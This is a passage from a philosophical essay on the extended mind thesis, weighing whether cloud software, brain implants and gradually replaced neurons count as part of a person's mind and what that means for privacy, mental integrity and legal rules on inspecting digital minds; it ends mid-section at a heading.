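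The feedback criterion fits generative AI better than the past-endorsement criterion does. Someone who drafts a plan with a model, objects to part of it, gets a revision and changes their mind as a result is in a two-way exchange, unlike someone who just asks for a dentist's address. The exchange proceeds in turns, so it is less continuous than steering a car.

### Scoring the five test cases

The table below applies the 1998 conditions and the feedback test to the phone user and the five test cases. Several entries are judgement calls, particularly those for people who do not exist yet.

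| Person and device | Constantly available? | Easily accessed? | Automatically trusted? | Endorsed in the past? | Continuous two-way feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone user (own notes and calendar) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only while writing or editing |
| Motor-implant user | When connected | Yes | No, the user checks the result | Does not apply | Yes |
| Mood-implant patient | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, with no chance to doubt it | No, only the device | Probably |
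| Cloud-memory user | While the service runs | Yes | Yes | Saved memories only | When planning, but hardly for lookups |
| Half-replaced person | Yes | Yes | Yes | As much as for any memory | Yes |
| Neuron-graft user | Yes | If the graft joins the brain's circuits | If the graft joins the brain's circuits | Unknown | If signals run both ways |

Under the 1998 conditions, a person who puts every appointment into a phone calendar and never tries to remember them is in much the same position as Otto. Someone who often answers "I don't know" without checking the phone is in a different position, and Clark and Chalmers say that in such a case the information counts less clearly as a belief. The calendar does less well on the feedback test, because checking an appointment is a one-way lookup.

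The motor-implant user gets the opposite result. The 1998 conditions are about stored information, and an implant that moves a cursor stores nothing for its user to look up. Adams and Aizawa noticed the same problem with the mathematician's pencil. But the implant easily passes the feedback test, because the user watches the cursor and corrects it from moment to moment. An ordinary computer mouse passes for the same reason. It would be strange if this made the motor implant part of the user's mind when the user's calendar was not, so the feedback test seems too easy to pass here.

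For Scangos's mood-implant patient, the hard question is whether the device realises her mood or only causes it. Tesink and colleagues suggest that the implant is in such close feedback with her brain that it could meet even strict conditions such as Palermos's and become part of what realises her mental states. But it stimulates only in short bursts, and a thermostat is also in a feedback loop with the room it heats. One could just as well compare the implant to a drug that measures out its own doses. A mood is also partly how a person feels, and Clark and Chalmers left open the possibility that experiences depend only on what happens inside the head.

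How well the cloud-memory user's software meets the criteria depends on what it is doing. A saved memory meets the 1998 conditions but hardly involves feedback. A plan that the user works out with the model involves feedback, but the user has not endorsed it in the past. A fact that the model fetches from the web on request involves neither feedback nor past endorsement. So even someone who accepts the extended mind thesis should not conclude that everything in the user's account is part of the user's mind, and two defenders could disagree about which files are.

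### When a company controls the prosthesis

The provider of a cloud prosthesis can switch it off or change it, whereas the shop that sold Otto his notebook has no such control. Having that power does not by itself affect the device's score. Clark and Chalmers would say that a surgeon has a similar power over Inga, and that this does not mean she has no memories.

A company that interrupts or closes a service can change whether it counts as part of the user's mind. A short outage is like Inga falling asleep, but a service that is often down when the user needs it is no longer constantly available, and closing the service removes whatever part of the mind was there. *New Scientist* reports that Clark worries that people who extend themselves with online services become vulnerable if the services stop. Implant users face this risk too. Tesink and colleagues describe Patient R, whose implant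 warned her of epileptic seizures. She had to have it removed after several years because its maker ran into financial trouble.

Suppose a company's overnight update changes an address stored in a user's device from 53rd Street to 51st Street without telling the user. The next morning, the entry is still available, easy to reach and trusted. If those three conditions are enough, the company has given the user a new belief. If the user must also have endorsed the entry in the past, they have lost a belief and gained only a false record that they will act on. Clark and Chalmers raised this puzzle when they asked whether Otto believes what someone else has written in his notebook, but they declined to give a general answer.

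Replacing the model can change far more than one entry. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) report in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. They also point out that a chatbot's memory features typically keep a profile of the user but lose the long exchange in which the user was working something out. A new model with the same saved files would therefore score as before on stored memories, but the loop that had developed between the user and the old model would be gone, and the user would have to build another.

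A user who knows that the provider changes the software without notice has good reason to double-check the prosthesis's output. Once they do, they no longer trust it automatically, so by the 1998 conditions the prosthesis becomes less a part of their mind, and a more gullible user of the same software would have a more extended mind.

### Location and material

Under the parity principle, a process's location does not affect whether it counts as mental. Whether its material matters is a separate question, because applying the principle requires first deciding whether the process would count as mental if it happened in the head. Someone who believes that only living cells can think would say that a silicon implant in the head is not thinking, and could consistently apply the principle to say the same about a silicon server. Clark and Chalmers get a different result because they take it as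 obvious that the Tetris implant is thinking, so their example relies on the assumption that material does not matter and gives little support for it.

The claim that location doesn't matter and the claim that material doesn't matter apply to different people. If doctors removed some of a patient's neurons, kept them alive in a dish and linked them back to the brain by radio, only the neurons' location would have changed. The half-replaced person's artificial neurons are exactly where the old ones were, and only the material is different. The cloud-memory user's software is both outside the head and made of something else, so it can be part of that person's mind only if neither location nor material matters.

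One could also count the artificial neurons as part of the mind but not the notebook. Adams and Aizawa object to the kind of process that goes on in paper and ink, and artificial neurons might carry out the same process as the cells they replaced.

For beliefs, Clark and Chalmers do have a reason to ignore what something is made of. They hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in a person's life, and paper can evidently play that role for Otto. This reasoning doesn't extend to conscious experience, which they allowed might depend on what is inside the head. The half-replaced person's artificial neurons are inside the head, so the 1998 argument doesn't settle whether those neurons would support any experience. The fading qualia argument about gradual replacement tries to show that they would.

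Clark's later work doesn't settle it either. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him describing cognition as "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", with the brain as its most active part. This description fits Otto, who has a whole brain and a notebook. The half-replaced person has much less of the organism left at the centre, and a full brain emulation has none.

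## Does an extended mind widen privacy or widen oversight?

If some of the cloud-memory user's beliefs are on a server, it may seem obvious that nobody should look at them without permission. But the extended mind thesis can also support inspecting the server. The argument for privacy goes like this:

1. An authority may not inspect a human mind without that person's consent.
2. Part of the cloud-memory user's mind is on the server.
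3. So an authority may not inspect that part of the server without the user's consent.

The argument for oversight is just as short:

1. An authority may inspect any computer on which a mind's thinking runs.
2. Part of the cloud-memory user's thinking runs on the server.
3. So an authority may inspect the server, including the part that does the user's thinking.

In both arguments the conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is the extended mind thesis applied to one person. The thesis is about where the mind is, so it gives no reason to prefer either argument. The choice depends on the first premises, which are moral claims. These claims don't conflict as long as humans think only with brains and digital minds think only with computers. Both apply to the cloud-memory user, so one of them needs an exception.

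Rejecting the extended mind thesis doesn't settle whether the user's files should be private either. A diary is private even though few people think it is part of its owner's mind. The rule that Bostrom and Shulman propose covers any hardware capable of hosting a digital mind, so an inspector could examine the server under it whether or not the thesis is true, though if it is true, an inspector who opens the user's files is reading part of a person.

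### The ethical parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy proposed the best-known moral premise for such cases, the ethical parity principle, in the 2007 book *Neuroethics*. The strong version holds that, because the mind extends into the world, altering the external props someone thinks with is morally on a par with altering their brain, other things being equal. The weak version holds that the two are on a par only to the extent that the reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes outside it. Someone who thinks Otto's notebook is only an aid to his mind can still accept the weak version.

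Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, argues that the strong version depends on an unstated premise, that everything that contributes to a mind's workings has the same moral value. Heinrichs thinks this is false. In one example, a baseball player catches a high ball by running so that it always appears to move in a straight line. The ball's flight is part of how the player solves the problem, but interfering with the ball only breaks the rules of the game, while interfering with the player's visual cortex would probably be a criminal assault. A defender of parity can reply that the ball was never part of the player's mind. Even so, two things could both be parts of a mind and need different amounts of protection, so the premise still needs an argument.

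Parity also doesn't determine how much protection a brain or a phone should get. Levy used the principle partly to make drugs and brain stimulation seem less alarming, by comparing them with psychotherapy and other familiar ways of changing a mind. So someone who cites parity to protect phones should be prepared for an official to cite it to justify searching brains, because society already accepts some searches of phones.

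In a later talk, Levy defends the principle against the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. They argue that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and so produce states the person has less control over. Levy answers that only an intervention's effects on the person matter, not the means in themselves. The two sides may be closer than they look, since a loss of control is itself an effect on the person. Changes outside the skull can also cause that loss, since Otto has no more chance to resist a secret change to his notebook than Inga has to resist one to her brain.

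### Extending protection outward

Tesink and colleagues ask what the extended mind thesis would mean for mental integrity, a person's right not to have their mind altered by others without consent. They think this right at least forbids intentionally changing someone's mental states by physically changing whatever realises them. Suppose Otto says he wants to visit the museum, and someone tears the page with the address out of his notebook. If the page realises one of his beliefs, tearing it out violates his mental integrity, and tampering with a phone could do the same. Brain devices would then no longer be a uniquely serious threat to the mind.

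Some devices would themselves gain protection. Putting a stimulator into a patient's brain interferes with her mind, though with her consent. If the stimulator later becomes part of what realises her moods, switching it off without her consent would also interfere with her mind.

On the extended view, prison may also remove part of a prisoner's mind by separating them from their phone and familiar surroundings, even if they suffer no further mental effects. Tesink and colleagues use this to question the common view that prison threatens mental integrity less than treating offenders with brain devices would. A critic could just as easily take this surprising implication as a reason to doubt the argument.

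Mental integrity is about altering a mind, but most oversight would begin with reading one. Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, covers both, dividing freedom of thought into a right not to reveal one's thoughts, a right not to have others manipulate them, and a right not to be penalized for them. If a mind is partly in external storage, the first right gives some protection against inspection of that storage, which is almost exactly the privacy argument given above.

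To explore manipulation, Carter imagines Otto with a brain implant that keeps his calendar in the cloud. In one case, a software update adds public holidays without telling him. In another, the company gives him far too little time to decide whether to accept an update that will insert advertisements and suggestions among his plans. In a third, an update deletes details that an algorithm classifies as unimportant. In the last, a different device suggests connections between ideas and so blocks insights he would have had himself.

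Carter concludes that all four violate Otto's freedom of thought, but the first case is doubtful. On Carter's test, a person has been manipulated if a belief bypassed their faculties and they can't easily get rid of it. There is no indication in the story that Otto can't delete the holidays. Carter offers the test as sufficient rather than necessary, so the verdict could still be right for another reason. The deletions are more worrying, because Otto can hardly ask for something back if he no longer knows he had it.

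Palermos goes furthest, in the 2025 book *Cyborg Rights*. Its central idea is mental data. By Capriati's account, this is information that changes over time, connects with the person's other stored information, and is held in an application that has become integrated with the person's thinking. The profile that the cloud-memory user's assistant revises after every conversation would probably qualify, though a static list of birthdays might not.

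Palermos argues in *Mind my extended mind* that such data may deserve the same treatment as information in the brain, and that damaging a device which forms part of someone's mind could count as assault. Palermos adds that people should find access to their devices more frightening than brain scanning. Decoding thoughts with a scanner is imprecise and needs a long session with a cooperative subject, while anyone who unlocks a phone can read years of its owner's memories in detail. This seems right about what an inspector could learn today, whether or not those memories are literally part of the owner's mind.

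Palermos proposes that only the user should be able to see the contents of an extended mind. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, call this the For My Eyes Only principle and find a problem with it. To comply, a cloud company would first have to find out which of its customers' files are parts of minds. Under the conditions Clark and Chalmers set, that depends on how often each customer consults a file and whether they trust it without checking, so the company would have to monitor its customers closely to learn which files it must not look at.

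The company could avoid this by treating every customer's files as private. That is probably the sensible policy, but it doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis. The files would have the protection that people already want for personal data, and nobody would need to know whether any of them was a belief.

### Why critics keep the boundary at the body

Buller (2011), in *Neurotechnology, Invasiveness and the Extended Mind*, accepts that some thinking may happen outside the body but denies that the person extends beyond it. A person in the moral sense is a subject of experiences, and Buller ties this closely to what someone perceives and feels through a body. The body need not be entirely biological. If a robotic arm worked and felt exactly like the original, it would be hard to deny that it was part of the body, and Buller thinks one might say the same of a blind person's cane.

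This gives fairly intuitive results for the test cases. The half-replaced person's artificial neurons would be inside the boundary if they did the work of the old ones, and the motor implant might be too. The cloud-memory user's server would be outside, since the user feels nothing through it. But Buller also allows that people can invade someone's privacy without touching their body, so opening the server could still be wrong even if it doesn't invade the user's body.

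In a later paper, *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, Buller (2025) argues that mental integrity mostly concerns conscious processes, whereas the states that can extend into devices are unconscious, so accepting the thesis would make minds only a little more vulnerable. But most of what is in a brain is also unconscious at any given moment. If someone erased Inga's memory of the museum's address while she slept, nothing conscious would change that night. The erasure presumably matters because of what she will think and do later, and Otto's missing page matters for the same reason.

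In *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014), DeMarco and Ford reject Levy's strong principle and substantially revise the weak one. Tesink and colleagues report two differences that they consider morally relevant: external parts are replaceable, and consciousness is located inside the person. The point about consciousness has the same problem as Buller's.

Heinrichs argues that irreplaceable contributors to thinking generally matter more, because losing one often means losing an ability. Otto could replace his notebook with photographs, or with tattoos, like the hero of the film *Memento*. But Heinrichs says a hearing implant that doctors fitted early in life and could not later replace would deserve as much protection as a natural inner ear. Replaceability depends on what is available now, so a device's moral importance can fall as technology improves.

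Heinrichs adds that Otto's notebook matters only because Otto does, and that Otto would still matter without it. This is true, but one could say much the same of any single neuron in his head.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) agrees with much of this but doubts that replaceability matters so much. It certainly matters little in an argument about inspection. If an authority copies the cloud-memory user's files and leaves the originals in place, the user has lost nothing that needs replacing, but the authority has still read everything. Replaceability bears on how bad it is to destroy or remove part of a mind. Even there, it gives an odd result for the half-replaced person. If the manufacturer keeps spare artificial neurons, each one would matter less than the irreplaceable cell it took over from, although the person thinks equally well with either.

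Capriati objects to *Cyborg Rights* on different grounds, arguing that people value their thoughts partly because no language captures them completely, and fear mind-reading because it might capture them. Stored data are already in words, pictures or sound, which is why they can move from one device to another. Capriati therefore puts thoughts and stored data in separate categories, and thinks the law should not treat interfering with someone's devices like manipulating their mind through torture.

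Capriati's argument is convincing about notes and photographs, and about torture, but less so about devices that pick up thoughts as they become words. The archive of T15, the man with the speech implant, includes recordings of brain activity from his private conversations, and anyone could copy that data to another machine. A brain emulation is a still harder case for Capriati, because everything it thought would be data that could move between computers. If being transferable stops something from being a thought, an emulation could never think, and that conclusion needs an argument about what minds can run on.

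### Reasons for leaving thought alone, and for looking

Levy's weak principle helps here because it makes a device's protection depend on whether the reasons for protecting brains also apply to that device. One reason is that people need to be able to try out an idea, including an ugly or foolish one, before deciding whether they believe it. This applies as much to the plans that the cloud-memory user drafts and abandons as to plans in anyone's head. Another reason is that getting into a brain may require surgery, which doesn't apply to a server.

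Another reason to protect private thoughts is that they don't normally harm anyone. The cloud-memory user may be an exception, because the server runs a large AI model that might itself be a digital mind, or might create one while working something out. Bostrom and Shulman's reasons for inspection would then apply to the user's server, but they concern that digital mind rather than the user.

A supporter of oversight could therefore give up the broad first premise and ask only to check the model, leaving the user's files closed. This would be much better, and it might work well for stored memories, since files and models can be kept apart under separate access controls. But when the user and the model plan something together, an inspector searching the model's internal states for a suffering mind might also see the user's half-formed plan.

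Inglese and Lavazza (2021), in *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want...*, give a reason for regulation that does concern the user. Some people may want to merge with machines, share all their brain data and let software make important decisions for them. Inglese and Lavazza accept that people should be free to live as they choose if they don't harm others, but they think such mergers may affect other citizens too. This could justify rules about which decisions a person may hand over, but it doesn't obviously justify reading the person's thoughts, because the harm would come from what the person and the software do.

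Clowes and colleagues give an example of such a harm. A recruiter named Janet relies on an AI system to judge applicants, and the system turns out to discriminate. If it is only a tool, most of the blame seems to fall on its developer. If it has become part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions are hers. So a user who claims a device as part of their mind to keep an inspector from reading it can't easily call it the company's product when it has treated someone unfairly.

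### Patient R

Patient R lost her seizure-warning implant when its maker ran into financial trouble, so her case is about removal rather than inspection. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, identifies her as Rita Leggett. The implant's warnings let her take medication in time and live an almost normal life, and she came to regard the device as part of herself. According to Gilbert and colleagues, she reported new abilities to act that seemed inseparable from the implant.

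The manufacturer had the device removed against her wishes. Gilbert and colleagues reported that she was still suffering emotional harm years later, and Cassinadri calls the harm severe and irreversible.

Tesink and colleagues compare two explanations of what was wrong with this. If her mind was entirely in her brain, removing the implant may have violated her mental integrity through the anguish and lost abilities that followed. If the implant was part of her mind, removing it was itself a violation, and the later harm made it worse. In practice, the extended view could let a patient object without proving that she had suffered, but she would have to show that the device had become part of her mind, which may be no easier.

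The case shows that losing a device can do lasting damage to someone who relies on it, but not that the device was part of the patient's mind. The implant gave warnings and she decided how to respond, so someone who holds the embedded view can describe it as an extremely valuable alarm. People can also suffer terribly from losing a home or a guide dog. Her sense that the implant belonged to her is some evidence that it was part of her mind, but Cassinadri also discusses a similar patient who felt estranged from herself because of the same kind of device. A rule based only on the hardware would therefore be wrong for at least one of them. Cassinadri's proposal would protect the biological person more strongly than the device.

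Patient R's case also makes the choice between privacy and oversight look less simple, because an authority could have seen the danger she was in without inspecting her mind. It could have overseen the manufacturer more closely instead, by checking whether the company had enough money to support its patients or by requiring it to arrange for someone else to do so.

### Why oversight would begin with phone users

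Under the broad first premise of the oversight argument, an authority may inspect any computer on which a mind's thinking runs. By the conditions in *The Extended Mind*, someone who relies fully on a phone calendar is already much like Otto. A navigation app that works out a route does something that would count as thinking if its user did it in their head. So if the extended mind thesis is true on those conditions, oversight begins with phone users, before anyone replaces a neuron. It might even reach them before the motor-implant user, who meets those conditions less well.

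The privacy argument has equally awkward consequences. If a phone is part of its owner's mind, smashing it would be an assault on that mind, and searching it would mean searching that mind. An absolute ban on inspecting minds would then stop investigators from reading the calendar on a suspect's phone, even when doing so might prevent a murder.

One way out is to require continuous two-way feedback before a device counts as part of a mind. That would exclude most calendar lookups, though it might include a phone user who spends an evening arguing with a chatbot about whether to change jobs. Another is to return to Bostrom and Shulman's narrower suggestion of inspecting only hardware that could host a digital mind. A phone may well be too weak for that. But when its owner asks an AI model for help, the model often runs on a large remote server, which the rule would cover for the same reason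 that it covers the cloud-memory user's server. An inspector could therefore still find the conversation about the job, even though the phone was exempt.

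## What happens to a legal line when neurons are replaced gradually?

Unlike a phone or a server, which adds to what a brain does, artificial neurons would take over the brain's own work, and surgeons might install them a few at a time. Anyone who wanted to exempt brains but not computers from inspection would then have to decide when the patient's brain had become a computer.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes one way neurons might be replaced, which he calls gradual uploading. A tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, and the procedure is repeated until no living neurons are left. The replacements might sit where the old neurons were, or they might send signals by radio to a computer that does the processing elsewhere. In the radio version, a half-replaced person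 would have half their cortex in a data centre, and so would also resemble the cloud-memory user.

In scan-and-copy uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer. Legislators could draw a line at the scan, because the process destroys the original brain and nobody is ever half-replaced, but gradual uploading has no such moment.

### The fading qualia argument

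Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that someone whose neurons were gradually replaced would still be conscious at the end, provided that each new part did exactly what the old neuron had done. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. The argument starts by supposing the opposite, with a robot whose silicon brain has the same organisation as a particular person's, neuron for neuron. The robot says and does whatever that person would, but it experiences nothing.

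Chalmers then imagines a series of cases between the person and the robot, each with slightly more silicon than the one before. The person is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. The robot, in the same situation, talks about them in the same way but has no conscious experience. So experience must disappear somewhere in the series, either suddenly or gradually.

If consciousness disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back could restore it. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that. Any particular point for the jump, such as when 50% or 25% of the neurons remain, would also be arbitrary.

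If consciousness disappears gradually, someone partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see bright red uniforms as tepid pink. But Joe's brain sends the same signals as the original person's, so he insists that the uniforms are vivid. He may complain about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly all of his own experience. Chalmers says that in every familiar case, rational and attentive people can form reasonable judgments about what they are experiencing. Because he finds both sudden and gradual loss of consciousness so implausible, he concludes that experience would probably not fade at all, and that the robot would be conscious too.

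### Objections from Searle, Schwitzgebel and Mogensen

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagines a patient who is going blind as their brain deteriorates. Doctors put silicon chips into the visual cortex, and then more elsewhere. In one version, the patient's experience shrinks while their behaviour stays normal. When the doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that they can't see anything, but hears their own voice say that they see a red object. Unlike Joe, who is mistaken about his experience, this patient knows that theirs is going but can't tell anyone.

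Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could be the horror Searle describes. The remaining neurons are firing just as they would if all were well, and Searle presumably doesn't attribute the horror to the chips. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that a new belief requires some change in what the brain is doing. It doesn't refute Searle's more modest point that behaviour could conceivably continue without consciousness. Chalmers grants that point and argues only that this wouldn't happen in the actual world.

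Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, raises a different objection, about whether to trust Joe's reports of his own experience. Chalmers's argument is meant to persuade people who are unsure whether the robot is conscious. These people don't accept the robot's own statement that it is, or they wouldn't need an argument. But Joe makes the same statement, and much of his brain is made of the same material as the robot's, so it is unclear why they should assume he is right. They could trust Joe because they trust the original person, or distrust him because they distrust the robot.

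Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be wrong. Suppose one part of the brain checks what a person is experiencing by sending queries to other parts. If surgeons replace the visual area with chips that send identical answers, the checking part will report vivid red whether or not the person experiences red. Chalmers had said that Joe is unlike patients who deny their blindness, because nothing is wrong with Joe's reasoning. But the philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, as Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Joe's brain counts as healthy only if a part that sends the right signals without producing any experience is working properly.

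This objection seems strong, because the reliability of ordinary people's reports is poor evidence about people with silicon in their heads.

 

Schwitzgebel and David Billy Udell had made a similar argument against the philosopher Susan Schneider's Chip Test, in which doctors replace a brain piece by piece and ask the patient whether anything has gone missing. A court that relied on testimony from someone with a half-replaced brain would have the same difficulty. Schwitzgebel still agrees with Chalmers's conclusion, but for other reasons.

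Mogensen's own objection is that Joe's experience might be neither vivid nor faded. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of activity in a brain, and so requires living tissue. As silicon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it occurs in a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the metal with gold, bit by bit. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether it is a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe has the original vivid experience, though he definitely has no fainter one. If so, he is never a conscious person who is badly wrong about his experience.

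This requires two controversial assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that humans evolved gradually from single cells, so a sharp boundary would be surprising in that case too. The second is holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. If holism is false, replacing only the neurons that handle vision might remove Joe's visual experience without his noticing, which is the kind of error Chalmers calls implausible. Chalmers accepts a form of holism, so he can't easily reject this assumption.

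### Does the patient keep their legal standing?

Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced every month, and thinks it very plausible that Dave survives all 100 months. If he does, he presumably still owns his house and owes his debts. He would also keep whatever protection from inspection he had as a human, unless there were a separate reason to remove it.

A scanned copy has a weaker claim if the original brain is still alive, since Chalmers finds it natural to say that the biological Dave keeps Dave's possessions. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it is inconsistent to accept that Dave survives gradual replacement but deny his standing to a copy made by a scan that destroys the original. The two procedures could produce physically identical brains, and they see no reason why the speed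 of replacement should decide whether the person survives.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that an object's history matters. A car is still the same car after a mechanic changes a few parts, but not if the mechanic throws all the parts away and builds another car of the same model from new ones. In the gradual case, the car's earlier states do much more to cause its later ones.

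If Wiley and Koene are right, a scanned copy has the same claim to a human's exemption as a person whose neurons were replaced gradually. If Weber is right, only one of two identical silicon brains might be exempt, and an inspector would need their medical records to tell which.

### Why the legal puzzle doesn't depend on consciousness

Even if the debate about whether consciousness survives neuron replacement were settled, it would still be difficult to say whether replacing any single neuron could justify treating the patient differently in law.

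If Chalmers is right, the patient's experience never changes and so gives no reason to change their legal treatment at any stage. If experience fades, each replacement removes too little to matter. On Mogensen's view, nobody can identify any particular replacement as the one that ends consciousness. If consciousness vanishes suddenly, a single replacement ends it, but nobody could find out which, because the patient behaves the same before and after.

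Losing consciousness would not obviously justify more inspection. A patient who no longer felt anything might have a weaker claim to privacy, but an inspector would also find no suffering in the patient's own mind, though the concern about dangerous AI would remain.

The legal puzzle is a sorites, an argument that reaches a surprising conclusion by many small steps. The traditional example is a heap of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. The version about oversight goes like this:

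1. An authority may not inspect the thoughts of a person with no artificial neurons.
2. If it may not inspect the thoughts of a person with a given number of artificial neurons, it may not inspect those of a person with one more.
3. So it may not inspect the thoughts of a person whose neurons are all artificial.

The same reasoning works in reverse. Suppose a wholly artificial mind, which the authority may inspect, is given living neurons one at a time. If one neuron never makes a legal difference, the authority may also inspect an ordinary human. Supporters of privacy and supporters of oversight can therefore both use the argument, and neither should be convinced when the other side uses it.

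*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) also puts the argument about consciousness in this step-by-step form. Chalmers denies that his fading qualia argument works that way, because he allows for a continuum and objects to the cases in the middle on separate grounds. Someone who dismisses the legal sorites as a trick would therefore still need to answer Chalmers's argument.

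The legal version's obvious weakness is its second step. As Weber notes about uploading, a chain of small, irrelevant differences may add up to a relevant one. A supporter of a legal line can therefore accept that replacing any single neuron makes no difference and still hold that replacing 80 billion does.

### Is it like the age of majority?

Law often draws sharp lines on a continuum. In many countries people can vote at 18 but not the day before, although nobody becomes wiser overnight. The law still needs a line to exclude young children, and checking a date of birth is far easier than examining everyone's judgment. This is a good answer to the sorites paradox, since it shows that a line can be reasonable even when no point on the continuum is special. But a voting age has several advantages that a limit on artificial neurons would lack.

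Age is a rough guide to judgment, which matters for voting. Five-year-olds and thirty-year-olds differ greatly in judgment, even if 17- and 18-year-olds do not. But in Chalmers's thought experiment, the patient has the same memories, judgment and habits at the end as at the beginning. Wiley and Koene make a related point about sorites arguments. Everyone agrees that a mound of sand differs from a single grain, and the puzzle is only where the change happens. With uploading, people still disagree about whether the start and end of the process differ in the relevant way.

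A supporter of the line could reasonably worry that more artificial neurons mean more hardware in which someone might hide another mind. But the number of neurons is a poor measure of that risk. Billions of chips that can each imitate only one neuron might be useless for running anything else, while one powerful, reprogrammable computer might be enough to run another mind.

Mistakes about voting age also do fairly little harm. A mature 17-year-old waits a year to vote, and nearly everyone else has had to wait too. But someone who crossed the neuron limit would lose the privacy of their thoughts, probably for life, and most people would never face the same loss.

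Patients could choose whether to change their share of artificial neurons, whereas nobody can change their date of birth. To stay below the limit, someone in the position of Searle's patient might turn down chips that would restore their sight. Speed limits also apply to something people can control, but they are meant to discourage speeding, and hardly anyone wants to discourage people from treating blindness.

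In Chalmers's companion argument, about "dancing" qualia, a switch passes control of up to a tenth of a brain between living neurons and an equivalent silicon circuit. A person whose brain was otherwise 45% artificial could use such a switch to move back and forth across a 50% limit without anyone noticing a difference in what they said or did.

Like the voting age, the limit has the advantage of providing a line. Inspectors need some line if they are to examine digital minds and leave humans alone, unless oversight increases by degrees.

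### Working through a 50% rule

Suppose a law lets an authority inspect all of a person's thinking once more than half of their neurons are artificial. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. A commonly quoted figure for the cerebellum is 69 billion, while *Small but Mighty* says only that it has more than 50 billion.

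The table uses the 69 billion figure. Its last two columns measure the artificial share by operations per second instead, assuming for simplicity that all living neurons perform the same number.

| Part replaced | Artificial neurons | Share of neurons | Share of operations if each chip performs five times as many as a neuron | Share of operations if each chip performs a fifth as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
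| Half the cortex | 8 billion | 9% | 34% | 2% |
| Whole cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 53% | 4% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 95% | 45% |

If the law counts neurons, a person whose entire cortex is artificial is exempt, although much of their thinking now runs on chips, while a person with an untouched cortex and an artificial cerebellum is open to full inspection. The second person would still be open to inspection if the cerebellum had only 50 billion neurons, since that is 58% of the total. *Small but Mighty* argues that the cerebellum also contributes to thinking, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But having four times as many neurons as the cortex doesn't mean it does four times as much of the thinking.

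The half-replaced person is at 9%, far from the limit. If the new cells were living, as in the neuron-graft user, they wouldn't count at all.

The total number of neurons in a brain is also uncertain. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the count of 86 billion came from the brains of four men who died aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. A patient with 43 billion artificial neurons would be exactly at the 50% limit if the total were 86 billion, but at 70% if it were 61 billion and 43% if it were 99 billion. Nobody could say precisely how many living neurons remained, even if the manufacturer knew exactly how many artificial ones it had supplied.

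Living neurons also die, so if the calculation used the neurons a person has now, someone could cross the limit without a new device or an operation. A person with 42 billion artificial and 44 billion living neurons would be just under the limit, and a stroke that killed slightly more than 2 billion of the living ones would put them over it.

A legislature could count only the cortex, on the grounds that it matters more for thinking. That would put the half-replaced person right on the line, and the count would be no more certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews a study that found between 10 and 25 billion cortical neurons in different people. Eight billion artificial neurons would be 80% of the lowest count and 32% of the highest.

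Measuring operations per second avoids counting cells, but it makes a person's legal position depend on how their chips are engineered. Someone with an artificial cortex would be at 48% if each chip performed four times as many operations as a living neuron, and at 53% if it performed five times as many. Faster chips could therefore expose all of that person's thinking to inspection, even if the chips sent the same signals at the same moments. Conversely, the person with the artificial cerebellum would drop to 45% and become exempt if their chips needed only a fifth as many operations as neurons.

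No one knows how many operations a living brain performs each second, either. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* reports estimates from 10 trillion to 10,000 trillion. If the cloud-memory user's remote software performed 100 trillion operations a second, it would account for about 91% of the combined total on the lowest estimate and about 1% on the highest.

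## Can a line between biological and artificial hardware be justified, and would it last?

A law could avoid thresholds by treating each part of a brain separately. An authority could inspect thinking that runs on artificial hardware but never thinking that runs on living cells, even in the same head. This rule is a substrate line, meaning that the material thinking runs on determines whether it is subject to oversight. Nobody would have to calculate what percentage of a brain is artificial, and the sorites paradox would cause less trouble because replacing a neuron would change the legal position of that neuron only.

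Exempting biological tissue from inspection would only partly protect the privacy of someone with half their cortex replaced by artificial hardware. The two halves constantly exchange signals, so an inspector watching the artificial half would also see whatever the living half sent it. A line between biological and artificial hardware also needs a justification, because it gives thoughts less privacy when they run on silicon.

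### Is the material itself a reason?

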